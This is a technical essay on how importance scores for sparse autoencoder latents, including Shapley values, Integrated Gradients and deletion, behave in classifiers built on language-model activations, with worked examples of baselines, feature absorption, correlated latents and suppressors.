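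Let $f$ be the classifier's output and $z_1,\dots,z_n$ the pooled activations of its latents. The simplest score is the coefficient $w_i$ of a linear classifier, which is the change in log-odds for each unit increase in $z_i$. It is the same for every text and depends on the latent's scale. A latent that usually fires at 20 has the same effect as one that usually fires at 0.5 if its coefficient is 1/40 as large, so ranking by coefficient favours latents with small activations.

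The other four scores compare one text with a baseline $\mathbf{z}'$. Gradient times input multiplies a latent's distance from the baseline by the slope of the output at the text itself:

$$\mathrm{GI}_i = (z_i - z'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}(\mathbf{z}).$$

The original version uses a baseline of zero, hence the name. Integrated Gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), replaces that slope with the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the text:

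$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (z_i - z'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\big(\mathbf{z}' + \alpha(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

Deletion resets one latent to its baseline value and leaves the others alone:

$$\mathrm{Del}_i = f(\mathbf{z}) - f(\mathbf{z}\ \text{with}\ z_i\ \text{set to}\ z'_i).$$

This resembles ablation, but the edit is to the classifier's input and the language model never runs.

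The Shapley value starts from the baseline and switches the latents to their real values one at a time, recording how far the output moves at each switch. The result can depend on the order, so the score is the average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the output with the latents in the set $S$ at their real values and the rest at the baseline. The fraction is the share of orderings of the latents in which exactly those in $S$ come before latent $i$. SHAP is the method and software that made these values popular. With both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to $f(\mathbf{z}) - f(\mathbf{z}')$, the difference in output between the text and the baseline.

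### Why they coincide in a linear classifier

If $f = b + \sum_i w_i z_i$, the slope for latent $i$ is $w_i$ everywhere. Gradient times input is then $w_i(z_i - z'_i)$, and Integrated Gradients gives the same result because it averages a constant. In deletion, the terms for all the other latents cancel. In the Shapley value, switching latent $i$ moves the output by the same amount whatever came before it. With one baseline, all four scores are

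$$w_i(z_i - z'_i).$$

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input on their GPT-2 classifier, and the scores never differed by more than 0.000001. They rightly present this as a test of their code. The agreement follows from the algebra of logistic regression, so it is not evidence about the latents.

The identity holds for the log-odds but not for the probability. The log-odds in the invented film review were 2.5, where the curve that turns log-odds into probabilities is much flatter than at zero. On the probability scale, with the same average baseline, the exclamation latent scores 0.14 under gradient times input, 0.30 under deletion, 0.32 under Shapley and 0.33 under Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a more extreme example of this effect, called saturation. The function $1-e^{-5x}$ rises by 0.993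 between 0 and 1, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input misses almost the whole rise.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, nevertheless argue for the plain gradient when inputs are continuous and the classifier is differentiable. They require that raising a feature with a positive score should raise the output, and they report that SHAP can mislead even on logistic regression. The linear formula shows one way this can happen. If the praise latent, with its weight of +0.9, fires below its average, its score is negative, even though raising it would make the classifier rate the review as more positive. The score correctly measures the effect of having less praise than usual, but its sign does not show which way to push the latent.

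### A case where they disagree

Now take two latents and the function

$$f = \max(0,\ z_1 + z_2 - 1),$$

which stays at zero until the combined activation passes 1. A unit in a small neural network could compute this. At $(2,1)$ the output is 2, and at the baseline $(0,0)$ it is 0.

| Score | First latent | Second latent | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Average effect of switching the latent on, over every order |
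| Integrated Gradients | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | The latent's part in the rise when all latents rise together |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 | Effect of removing the latent if the present slope held all the way down |
| Deletion | 2 | 1 | 3 | Actual fall when this latent alone returns to the baseline |

The Shapley value averages each latent's contribution over the two orders in which they can be switched on. If the first latent is switched on first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second then adds 1. If the second is switched on first, it adds nothing, because it only just reaches the threshold, and the first then adds 2. The averages are 1.5 for the first latent and 0.5 for the second.

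Integrated Gradients increases both latents in step. The output stays flat for the first third of the path and then has a slope of 1 in each latent, so each latent scores two-thirds of its activation. The corner in the function is not a problem, because *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that scores for functions with such corners match the scores for smoothed versions.

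Gradient times input uses only the slope at $(2,1)$, which is 1 for both latents, so their scores are 2 and 1. Deletion gives the same scores because the output falls by 2 when the first latent is deleted, to $f(0,1)=0$, and by 1 when the second is deleted, to $f(2,0)=1$. This match is a coincidence. If the second latent fired at 0.5, the first would score 1.5 under deletion but still 2 under gradient times input. The deletion scores add up to more than the output because deleting the first latent already brings the output to zero, and deleting the second as well removes nothing more.

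All of these numbers are valid. Deletion gives, by construction, the exact effect of removing one latent. It is unsuitable for dividing the whole output among the latents, and the choice between Shapley and Integrated Gradients for that purpose is less clear. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) traces the 2:1 split to a property called proportionality. Unlike Shapley, Integrated Gradients divides the total in proportion to the inputs when the output depends only on their sum and the baseline is zero.

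Sundararajan and Najmi also compare Integrated Gradients and Shapley values on $\min(z_1,z_2)$ at $(5,1)$. A classifier might compute something like this if it needed two latents to fire together. Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the second latent, since only the smaller input limits the result. Shapley gives each latent 0.5, because neither has any effect alone. (The paper prints 2.5 and −1.5 instead, but these don't follow from its definition.) Sundararajan and Najmi find neither answer obviously better, and I see no way to choose between them mathematically.

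Uniqueness theorems don't show which method is best either. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own list of desirable properties, so choosing a list amounts to choosing a method.

### Curves and trees

An additive model gives each latent its own curve, so that $f = b + \sum_i g_i(z_i)$. Deletion and Shapley both reduce to

$$g_i(z_i) - g_i(z'_i),$$

the difference in the curve's height between the text and the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the same result if the curve is smooth enough to have slopes. Gradient times input doesn't. If a curve rises until the latent reaches 2 and is flat afterwards, a latent firing at 3 scores zero, however high the curve has climbed. For detectors such as RAGLens, the curve itself is the best global explanation, and its height gives the local score.

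A decision tree's output is flat between sudden jumps, so gradients are useless for scoring its features. The traditional score is gain, the total improvement in training fit from all the splits on a feature. Sarpong and Commey note that gain fails a basic test called consistency, because a feature's score can fall when the model changes to depend on it more. TreeSHAP avoids this problem by computing exact Shapley values quickly from the structure of the trees. Its two versions give different scores when features are correlated.

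Deletion and Shapley give different scores for the tree from the previous section, which required praise above 1 and complaint below 1. If we count a positive classification as 1 and a negative one as 0, the tree outputs 0 for both the invented review and the zero baseline. Deletion gives praise a score of 0 and complaint a score of −1, since removing only the complaint would make the classification positive. Shapley gives them +0.5 and −0.5. Unlike deletion, it takes into account that praise would have made the classification positive if the complaint hadn't been there.

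### Baselines when most latents are silent

About 87% of the latent activations in Xie and Al-Moubayed's data are zero. With a baseline of zero, every inactive latent scores zero, so the explanation includes only active latents. With an average baseline, an inactive latent scores $-w_i\mu_i$. In a review without exclamation marks, the exclamation latent would score $-0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.4$, so the absence of exclamation marks counts against a positive rating.

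Most such contributions are tiny, but there can be thousands of them. Suppose 1,000 silent latents each have a weight of 0.5 and an average activation of 0.01. Each contributes only −0.005, too little to appear in any list of top features, but together they lower the log-odds by 5. In a real classifier, weights of opposite signs would cancel some of this.

Xie and Al-Moubayed chose the average baseline because, with a zero baseline, gradient times input would be zero for every silent latent. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) argue more generally in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. In their example, being male contributes 0 to a prediction if men are coded as 0, but −10 if they are coded as 1 in an equivalent model. This objection is weaker for latents, where zero means that the latent didn't fire. The average baseline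 has a different problem, because it represents a nonexistent text on which thousands of latents are all slightly active.

One alternative is to compute the scores against many real texts and average them. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that for linear models this gives the same answer as using the average text as the baseline. The answers generally differ for nonlinear models, such as Xie and Al-Moubayed's second classifier, a neural network with one hidden layer. They compute its SHAP scores with DeepExplainer, an approximation that replaces each hidden unit's slope with its change in output divided by its change in input. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, this ratio is exactly the average slope along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The "SHAP" scores are therefore Integrated Gradients averaged over 100 baseline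 reviews, while the scores reported as Integrated Gradients use the mean of those reviews as a single baseline. Apart from numerical error, only the baseline differs, yet the two rankings have a correlation of just 0.62.

The baseline also affects how much computation is needed. Exact Shapley values require the output for every subset of latents, which is infeasible for the network's 116 inputs. However, only about 23 of them are active on an average review. With a zero baseline, the inactive ones drop out of the calculation, leaving roughly eight million subsets, which is manageable for such a small network.

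Researchers can also choose a baseline to fit the question. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a refused loan against a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable characteristics, such as age, so that only things the applicant could change receive a score. To measure the effect of the exclamation marks in a film review, a reasonable baseline would be the same review without them.

### Averaging over a dataset

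To get a global score, researchers average local ones, and here a natural choice goes wrong. For a linear classifier, the mean signed SHAP value over $N$ texts is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} w_i(z_{e,i} - \mu_i) = w_i(\bar{z}_i - \mu_i),$$

where $\bar{z}_i$ is the latent's average over the evaluated texts and $\mu_i$ its average over the baseline texts. If both sets are random samples of the same data, the two averages differ only by sampling error, and the score tends to zero however important the latent is.

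Xie and Al-Moubayed use this score, with 2,000 evaluation reviews and 100 baseline reviews drawn from random splits of one dataset. The variance of the difference is proportional to $1/2000 + 1/100$, so about 95% of it comes from the baseline reviews. A different sample of 100 could easily reverse the sign of a latent's score. The sign therefore carries almost no information, but the size still carries some, because sampling error tends to be larger for latents with large weights and variable activations.

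Averaging absolute values avoids the cancellation:

$$|w_i|\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{N} |z_{e,i} - \mu_i| .$$

If the exclamation latent has a weight of 0.8 and its activation is 0 on half the reviews and 1.0 on the rest, its local scores are −0.4 and +0.4. These scores average to zero, while their mean absolute value is 0.4. Taking absolute values removes the direction, but in a linear classifier the sign of the weight shows it.

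Even a mean absolute value can understate the importance of a latent that is rare but decisive. A latent with a weight of 2 that fires at 5 on 1% of texts adds 9.9 to the log-odds whenever it fires, enough to decide almost any case. Its mean absolute score is only about 0.2, half that of the exclamation latent. A global ranking is therefore a poor guide to individual predictions, and it helps to also report each latent's average over only the texts on which it fires.

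### How often methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use such scores at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Twenty-four thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

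The team then compared six methods on data about defendants, loans, news and images. For a neural network that predicted defendants' risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders on multiple cases. For a news classifier, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. This measure is strict, since two lists can share many words and still order them differently.

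On the defendant data, gradient times input consistently agreed with Integrated Gradients, and the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. The two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This pattern follows from the formulas, because the plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while the other two methods multiply a slope by a distance from the baseline. Much of the reported disagreement is therefore between scores that measure different quantities.

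Sarpong and Commey turn this into the principle that disagreement between methods is informative about a model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a path and a way of removing features. Taken literally, this is too strict, because methods that shared everything would usually be the same method. Shapley and deletion scores can share a baseline and an output and still differ, as in the worked example. This difference is informative because the scores would be equal in an additive model, so a gap shows that the latents interact.

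More recent work finds the same sensitivity within single methods and across classifiers. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which studies flood detection in radar images, stresses that one method's scores can shift with its baseline and other settings. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how methods remove features and handle interactions, and searches for regions of the input space where explanations agree. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could have substantially different scores. Agreement was strong between models of the same type and much weaker between different types, such as trees and linear models. Replacing a logistic regression with boosted trees could therefore change the list of important latents without changing any predictions.

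### Choosing a score

In a user study by Krishna and colleagues, 86% of responses about resolving disagreements between methods described either an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or no rule at all. A better approach is to decide which change the score should predict. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) does this in its definition of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the observed effects of a stated set of interventions within a stated tolerance.

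Which method predicts better depends on which latents the test resets. In the worked example, deletion scores exactly predict the effect of resetting either latent alone, while each Shapley value is off by 0.5. If the test resets both latents together, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 2, while the deletion scores predict 3. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) also finds that standard measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Researchers who chose the measure after seeing the results could therefore make almost any method look best.

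For a logistic regression on latents, the practical choice is to use $w_i(z_i - z'_i)$ on the log-odds and state the baseline $z'$. For other classifiers, Sarpong and Commey recommend three steps before treating a disagreement between two methods as real. The first is to check that both methods explain the same output and the same features, the second is to compare their baselines and ways of removing features, and the third is to measure the approximation error. If latents are correlated, the analyst must also decide whether to use conditional Shapley values, which can give importance to a latent the classifier doesn't use.

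### Why agreement is weak evidence

Several methods can pick out the same latents without providing independent evidence. On a linear classifier, the methods reduce to the same formula. On other classifiers, they often share a baseline, and an unsuitable baseline can distort all their scores in the same way.

The methods also use the same classifier. Every method in this section that uses a baseline gives the exclamation latent +2.0 on the log-odds when the baseline is the average review, although ablating the latent did not change the language model's choice. None of these methods runs the language model, so another method of the same kind would also give +2.0.

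*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training objective, so developers can adjust how much the methods agree. The resulting model may be easier to explain, but the agreement can't serve as an independent check on the explanations because the model was trained to produce it.

Even when methods agree on a feature's score, the score may not show how the classifier itself responds to changes in that feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) considers all methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and whose scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the scores for each model. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. The paper proves that sufficiently flexible model classes contain pairs of models for which every such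 method gives a feature the same score in both, although raising the feature slightly increases one model's output and decreases the other's. This result doesn't apply to logistic regression, because its weights determine how it behaves on every input. For a neural network trained on latents, the only way to find out which way the output moves is to change the latent and measure the output.

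## Split, absorbed and correlated features

Importance scores can accurately reflect the classifier's arithmetic and still rank latents misleadingly. This can happen when several latents share one concept (splitting), when a specific latent fires in place of a general one (absorption), or when latents fire together (correlation).

### Naming the first letter

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting and absorption on a task with a clear right answer, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few solved examples followed by an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:", and recorded the activation at the word "dog". They trained a logistic regression for each letter on these activations, using 80% of the words and keeping the rest for testing. They then searched each SAE for the latent whose encoder direction was closest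 to the regression's weights.

For each letter, one or a few latents clearly stood out, but no SAE matched the regression's F1. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the first-letter latents were usually right when they fired but missed many words. In SAEs with many active latents, they missed fewer words but were wrong more often when they fired.

Splitting explains some of the misses. To detect it, the team trained a classifier on the best $k$ latents, added one more, and counted a split if F1 rose by more than 0.03. In one SAE, the letter L was split across two latents, 7112 for words starting with a lowercase "l" and 7657 for words starting with a capital. Splitting does little harm if the reader finds both latents.

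Absorption is harder to notice. In the "short" example from earlier, the latent for words starting with S is latent 6510 of an SAE at layer 3, with an F1 of 0.81. On "short", latent 1085 fires instead, and it also fires on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the regression's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent. The effect vanished when the team removed the "starts with S" part of latent 1085's direction before ablating it.

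To show where absorption comes from, Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE with four latents on artificial activations built from four features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let feature 1 fire only when feature 0 also fired, just as "short" only occurs with "starts with S". The latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 added both features' directions to the reconstruction. This reconstruction was just as good but used one active latent instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption.

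The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts a case only if none of the letter's own latents fire and one other latent has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often showed less absorption than those trained on 500 million.

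### What this does to the scores

Splitting a concept across latents lowers each latent's global score. Suppose a concept appears in 40% of texts and adds 2 to the log-odds each time. With one latent and a baseline of zero, its mean score is 0.8. If the SAE splits it into two latents that each fire on a different 20% of texts, each has a mean of 0.4, and another latent with a mean of 0.5 now ranks above both. The local scores don't change, because whichever latent fires still gets +2.

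Absorption distorts local scores too. Suppose a latent for the word "gorgeous" has absorbed praise in the invented film review, so the praise latent stays at zero. The praise latent's weight is 0.9 and its average activation is 1.0, so its contribution is $0.9 \times (0 - 1.0) = -0.9$. A reader would conclude that a lack of praise counted against a review that calls the film gorgeous. The score is faithful to the classifier, since the praise latent was below its average, but the latent's inactivity doesn't mean the review lacks praise. With a baseline of zero, the praise latent contributes nothing, and the classifier appears to rely on a single word.

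Absorption can also make predictions less accurate. If "gorgeous" is rare in the training reviews, the classifier may never learn a useful weight for the latent that absorbed the praise, so it misses that evidence when it classifies a review containing the word.

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) reports a more extreme kind of splitting in GPT-2 Small. The SAEs were trained on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For concepts with only two possible values, the SAEs tended to learn far more than two latents, with no clear interpretation. When one relevant attribute was even slightly weaker than another, the SAEs also tended to learn only the stronger one. No scoring method can fix this, because no latent represents the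 weaker attribute.

### Dividing credit between latents that fire together

Suppose two latents always fire together at the same strength $z$, and that the concept they carry is worth 2, meaning that each unit of $z$ should add 2 to the log-odds. A rival latent $r$ fires independently and is worth 1.5. The classifier computes

$$b + w_1 z + w_2 z + 1.5\,r = b + (w_1+w_2)\,z + 1.5\,r ,$$

so the training data determine only the sum $w_1+w_2 = 2$. (Penalties also shrink all the weights a little, which I ignore here.)

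An L2 penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Weights of 2 and 0 add 4, while weights of 1 and 1 add 2, the lowest possible for two weights that sum to 2. Each latent therefore gets a weight of 1, and the rival ranks first with 1.5 even though the concept matters more to the output.

An L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss. If two identical latents share a total weight of 2, that sum is 2 whether the weights are 2 and 0, 1 and 1, 1.3 and 0.7, or any other split without a negative weight. All of these splits have exactly the same loss, so the choice between them depends on details of the fitting software, such as the order in which it updates the weights. Either latent may rank first and the other last.

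Adding the two latents' contributions gives 2 under either penalty and restores the order.

The tie under L1 disappears if one latent fires more strongly. If it fires at $2z$ and its twin at $z$, L1 gives the stronger latent all the weight, because it can make the same contribution with a smaller weight. L2 gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.4, so they contribute 1.6 and 0.4 per unit of $z$. Both penalties give the stronger latent more credit, even though the two latents carry the same information.

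An SAE is unlikely to learn two latents that always fire together on the same activations. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together, an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations can't reliably separate them, so it may well store them as one latent. Two latents can more easily have nearly identical values after pooling over a text. For example, latents for opening and closing quotation marks fire on different tokens, but their pooled values rise and fall together because the marks appear in the same texts.

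### A high score for a latent unrelated to the class

A latent can have a large weight even if it carries no information about the class. Let latent 1 be signal plus noise, $z_1 = s + d$, and latent 2 the noise alone, $z_2 = d$. The best classifier computes $z_1 - z_2 = s$, with weights of 1 and −1. By weight size, latent 2 is as important as latent 1. Statisticians call latent 2 a suppressor because it improves the prediction by removing noise from another input.

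This could easily happen in a stacked classifier. If a researcher sums activations over each review, the praise latent's total grows with both the amount of praise and the length of the review. A latent for full stops tracks length, so the classifier may give it a negative weight to correct for length. The weight would look like evidence that full stops make a review negative. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example, in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need to adjust the reading for age.

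*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) raised the problem for brain recordings, where a surgeon who trusted classifier weights might cut in the wrong place. In one of its examples, the first of two channels has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, and the second has a correlation of 0.04, which is sampling noise. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class.

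Haufe and colleagues distinguish a filter from a pattern. The filter is the weight vector $\mathbf{w}$, which describes how to extract the signal from the inputs. The pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each input. For a linear classifier with output $f$, they obtain it from

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\Sigma\,\mathbf{w}}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. Each entry is the covariance between one input and the output, divided by the output's variance. If signal and noise are independent, the filter $(1, -1)$ becomes the pattern $(1, 0)$, and the suppressor gets nothing.

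Switching to another scoring method may not help. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that permutation importance, which shuffles one feature and measures how much accuracy drops, can also assign importance to the suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that common explanation methods share the problem.

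These methods describe the classifier correctly, since its output does change when someone edits the noise latent. The pattern instead shows which latents carry the signal, and it can give a high score to a latent whose weight is zero.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

The same choice appears within Shapley values. Both versions switch latents on one at a time, but they treat the latents that are still off differently. The interventional version fills them in from the data as a whole, ignoring the latents already on. For a linear classifier this gives the familiar $w_i(z_i-\mu_i)$. The conditional version fills them in only from texts that match the latents already on, so

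$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathbf{Z}) \mid \mathbf{Z}_S = \mathbf{z}_S\big].$$

If one twin is on, the conditional version infers that the other must be on too.

The table shows both versions, and the covariance underlying Haufe and colleagues' pattern, for the examples above. In the first two rows, each latent is one unit above its average. In the last row, the signal is one unit above its average and the noise is three units above its average. The twins' shared activation, the rival, the signal and the noise each have a variance of 1, and the signal and noise follow independent normal distributions.

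| Classifier | Interventional | Conditional | Covariance with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twins weighted 1 and 1, rival 1.5 | 1, 1, 1.5 | 1, 1, 1.5 | 2, 2, 1.5 |
| Twins weighted 2 and 0, rival 1.5 | 2, 0, 1.5 | 1, 1, 1.5 | 2, 2, 1.5 |
| Signal plus noise weighted 1, noise −1 | 4, −3 | 1.5, −0.5 | 1, 0 |

Interventional values reproduce whatever split between the twins the penalty produced. Conditional values give the twins equal scores, but this divides the credit between them, so the rival still ranks first. They also reduce the suppressor's score, but not to zero. Only the covariance ranks the concept first and gives the suppressor a score of zero, but it counts the concept twice, so its scores don't add up to the output.

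Conditional values can also mislead, by crediting a latent that the classifier ignores. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives the example of a model that outputs its first input, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the second input agrees with the first 90% of the time and both are 1, the unused second input has a conditional value of 0.2, out of a total of 0.5, and an interventional value of zero. When Chen and colleagues added the unused body mass index to their mortality explanation, the scores of the inputs the model used fell. The conditional score of a latent therefore depends on which other latents the analyst includes.

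Interventional values evaluate the classifier on feature combinations that never occur, such as one twin feature on and the other off. This is harmless in a linear classifier, but a neural network's output on such inputs may be almost arbitrary because it was never trained on them.

Sarpong and Commey describe how statisticians disagree about whether to use interventional or conditional values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional values for almost every purpose because conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional values for risk management because the impossible inputs used for interventional values can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. Another argument for conditional values is that they can expose proxies, such as correlated inputs through which a lending model depends on a sensitive characteristic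 it is never given.

Conditional values are hard to use in practice with stacked classifiers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) stresses that these values require a model of how the features depend on one another. Chen and colleagues assume a normal distribution, which fits pooled latents badly when most of them are zero. Interventional values are the better default for explaining the classifier itself, and the covariance is a quick extra check on which latents contain the signal.

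### A different dictionary, a different list

Retraining an SAE can change which latents it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as the same latent if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents matched in SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M, and 30% in SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of latents appeared in only one.

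A latent may not reappear when the SAE is retrained, even if its description is good. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations well. Its closest partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher whose classifier ranked the citation latent first might not find it again after retraining the SAE.

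The unmatched latents may matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent of one SAE reappeared in the others. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them, though many reappeared in nearly all and a smaller group in almost none. Their SAEs were smaller than Paulo and Belrose's, and they compared only decoder directions, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable. Removing stable latents damaged the language model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents more often responded to surface details such as punctuation and fragments of words.

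That is reassuring about next-word prediction but less so for a classifier. A class label can depend on surface details, such as the full stops that separated human text from ChatGPT's, so an unstable latent could rank near the top for importance.

The amount of training data also affects which latents an SAE learns. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2.2% of latents matched the reference after 5 million tokens, 16.9% after 25 million and 28.9% after 50 million. Two of their three example pairs have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. If so, different starting weights would probably have produced even fewer matches. But reconstruction and single-latent classifier accuracy were often close to the reference even with little data, so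 good accuracy does not indicate that another SAE would yield the same important latents.

### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in several models, the most important latents are less reproducible than others. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation effects had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

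Many language models produce a handful of extremely large activation values at a few token positions, often the first. Because of them, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. An SAE could reproduce this direction with one latent. But a top-k SAE limits only the number of active latents, so it can equally use dozens that each point partly along the direction and whose other components cancel out. Many different sets of latents can do this, and each training run produces a different one.

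These latents have to fire together for the cancellation to work. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B pointed at least slightly along the dominant direction. This is indirect but fairly strong evidence that massive activations make latents vary together. The cancellation also explains the large ablation effects, because removing one latent leaves the others' components uncancelled. This accounted for 88% to 100% of the damage in the models the paper checked.

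The finding concerns rankings by ablation, so the same latents may not dominate a stacked classifier's scores. Pooling can still give them high scores, however. If a latent fires at a similar, very high value on the first token of every text, max pooling makes it nearly constant. Its score is then near zero with an average baseline, but with a baseline of zero even a small weight can produce a large score. Leaving out the first token removes most of the problem in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen-2.5-7B. The two Gemma 2 models the paper tested don't show the reversal.

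Where the reversal occurs, the paper's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In affected models, this raised the share of top-50 latents that matched across runs from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving latents that point along that direction out of the ranking gave a share of 77.5–96%. Retraining changed the accuracy of classifiers on 20 latents, averaged over four tasks, by less than one percentage point, so their accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

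### Grouping, refitting and knockoffs

The most direct way to fix split credit is to score groups of latents by adding their signed contributions. For the suppressor pair, this gives $4 - 3 = 1$, which equals the signal, whereas adding absolute values gives 7. For a global score, the analyst adds the signed contributions within each text, then averages the absolute values of the totals across texts.

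Choosing the groups is harder. Correlated activations can identify near-duplicate latents, but they miss the two latents for L, because one fires on words starting with a capital L and the other on words starting with a lowercase one. Comparing directions can find that pair, since both align with the regression direction for L. Neither method finds an absorbing latent such as 1085, because it fires in place of the general latent and its direction has a similarity of only 0.12 with the concept's. The groups also need to be chosen before anyone sees the scores, since a large enough group can outrank almost anything.

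Gerasimov and colleagues provide some indirect support for grouping. Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in another run, but together they span a similar subspace in every SAE. Different runs seem to divide the same region of the activation space in different ways, so a score for the whole region is more likely to stay similar when the SAE is retrained than a score for one latent.

Refitting the classifier on resampled training texts shows which importance scores depend on the particular sample. Under an L1 penalty, for example, the weight may move from one of two closely correlated features to the other. Resampling is a better test than changing the random seed when the classifier has an L2 penalty, because the loss then has a single minimum that every run should reach.

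Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, turn this into a score they call feature persistence. They standardise the latents, keep the 16 to 256 that differ most between the classes, fit L1 classifiers and take each latent's median rank across the fits. The median reduces the effect of one unusual fit but doesn't solve the twin problem. Suppose L1 gives all the weight to the first twin in three fits out of five and to the second twin in the other two. The first twin's median rank is then 1, the rival's is 2 and the second twin's is 3, although the twins are interchangeable. Stable ranks can also mislead, because an L2 penalty puts the rival first every time. The paper uses persistence to shortlist latents for steering and then chooses among them by hand, so its steering results don't test the ranking.

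Refitting the SAE tests more but takes more compute. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the latents most likely to reappear in other runs. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a standard SAE. Importance scores computed on such an SAE would at least refer to latents that also appear in other runs.

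Knockoffs address a different error, selecting latents that add nothing to the prediction. For every latent, the analyst generates an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no connection of its own to the class label. The analyst then fits the classifier to both and selects a latent only if its importance score exceeds its copy's by a margin chosen to control the expected share of false selections. Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 latents of the sentiment classifier mentioned earlier and kept about a quarter of them.

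The knockoff guarantee depends on a good model of how the latents vary together, and Enkhbayar's normal approximation is a rough fit for values that are mostly zero. Knockoffs also can't distinguish between twin latents. Each twin fully determines the other, so a valid copy has to be identical to the original, and neither latent can score higher than its copy. A single knockoff for the pair avoids this, but the analyst must again know which latents belong together. Suppressors can pass the test because the noise latent improves the prediction once the classifier has the noisy signal.

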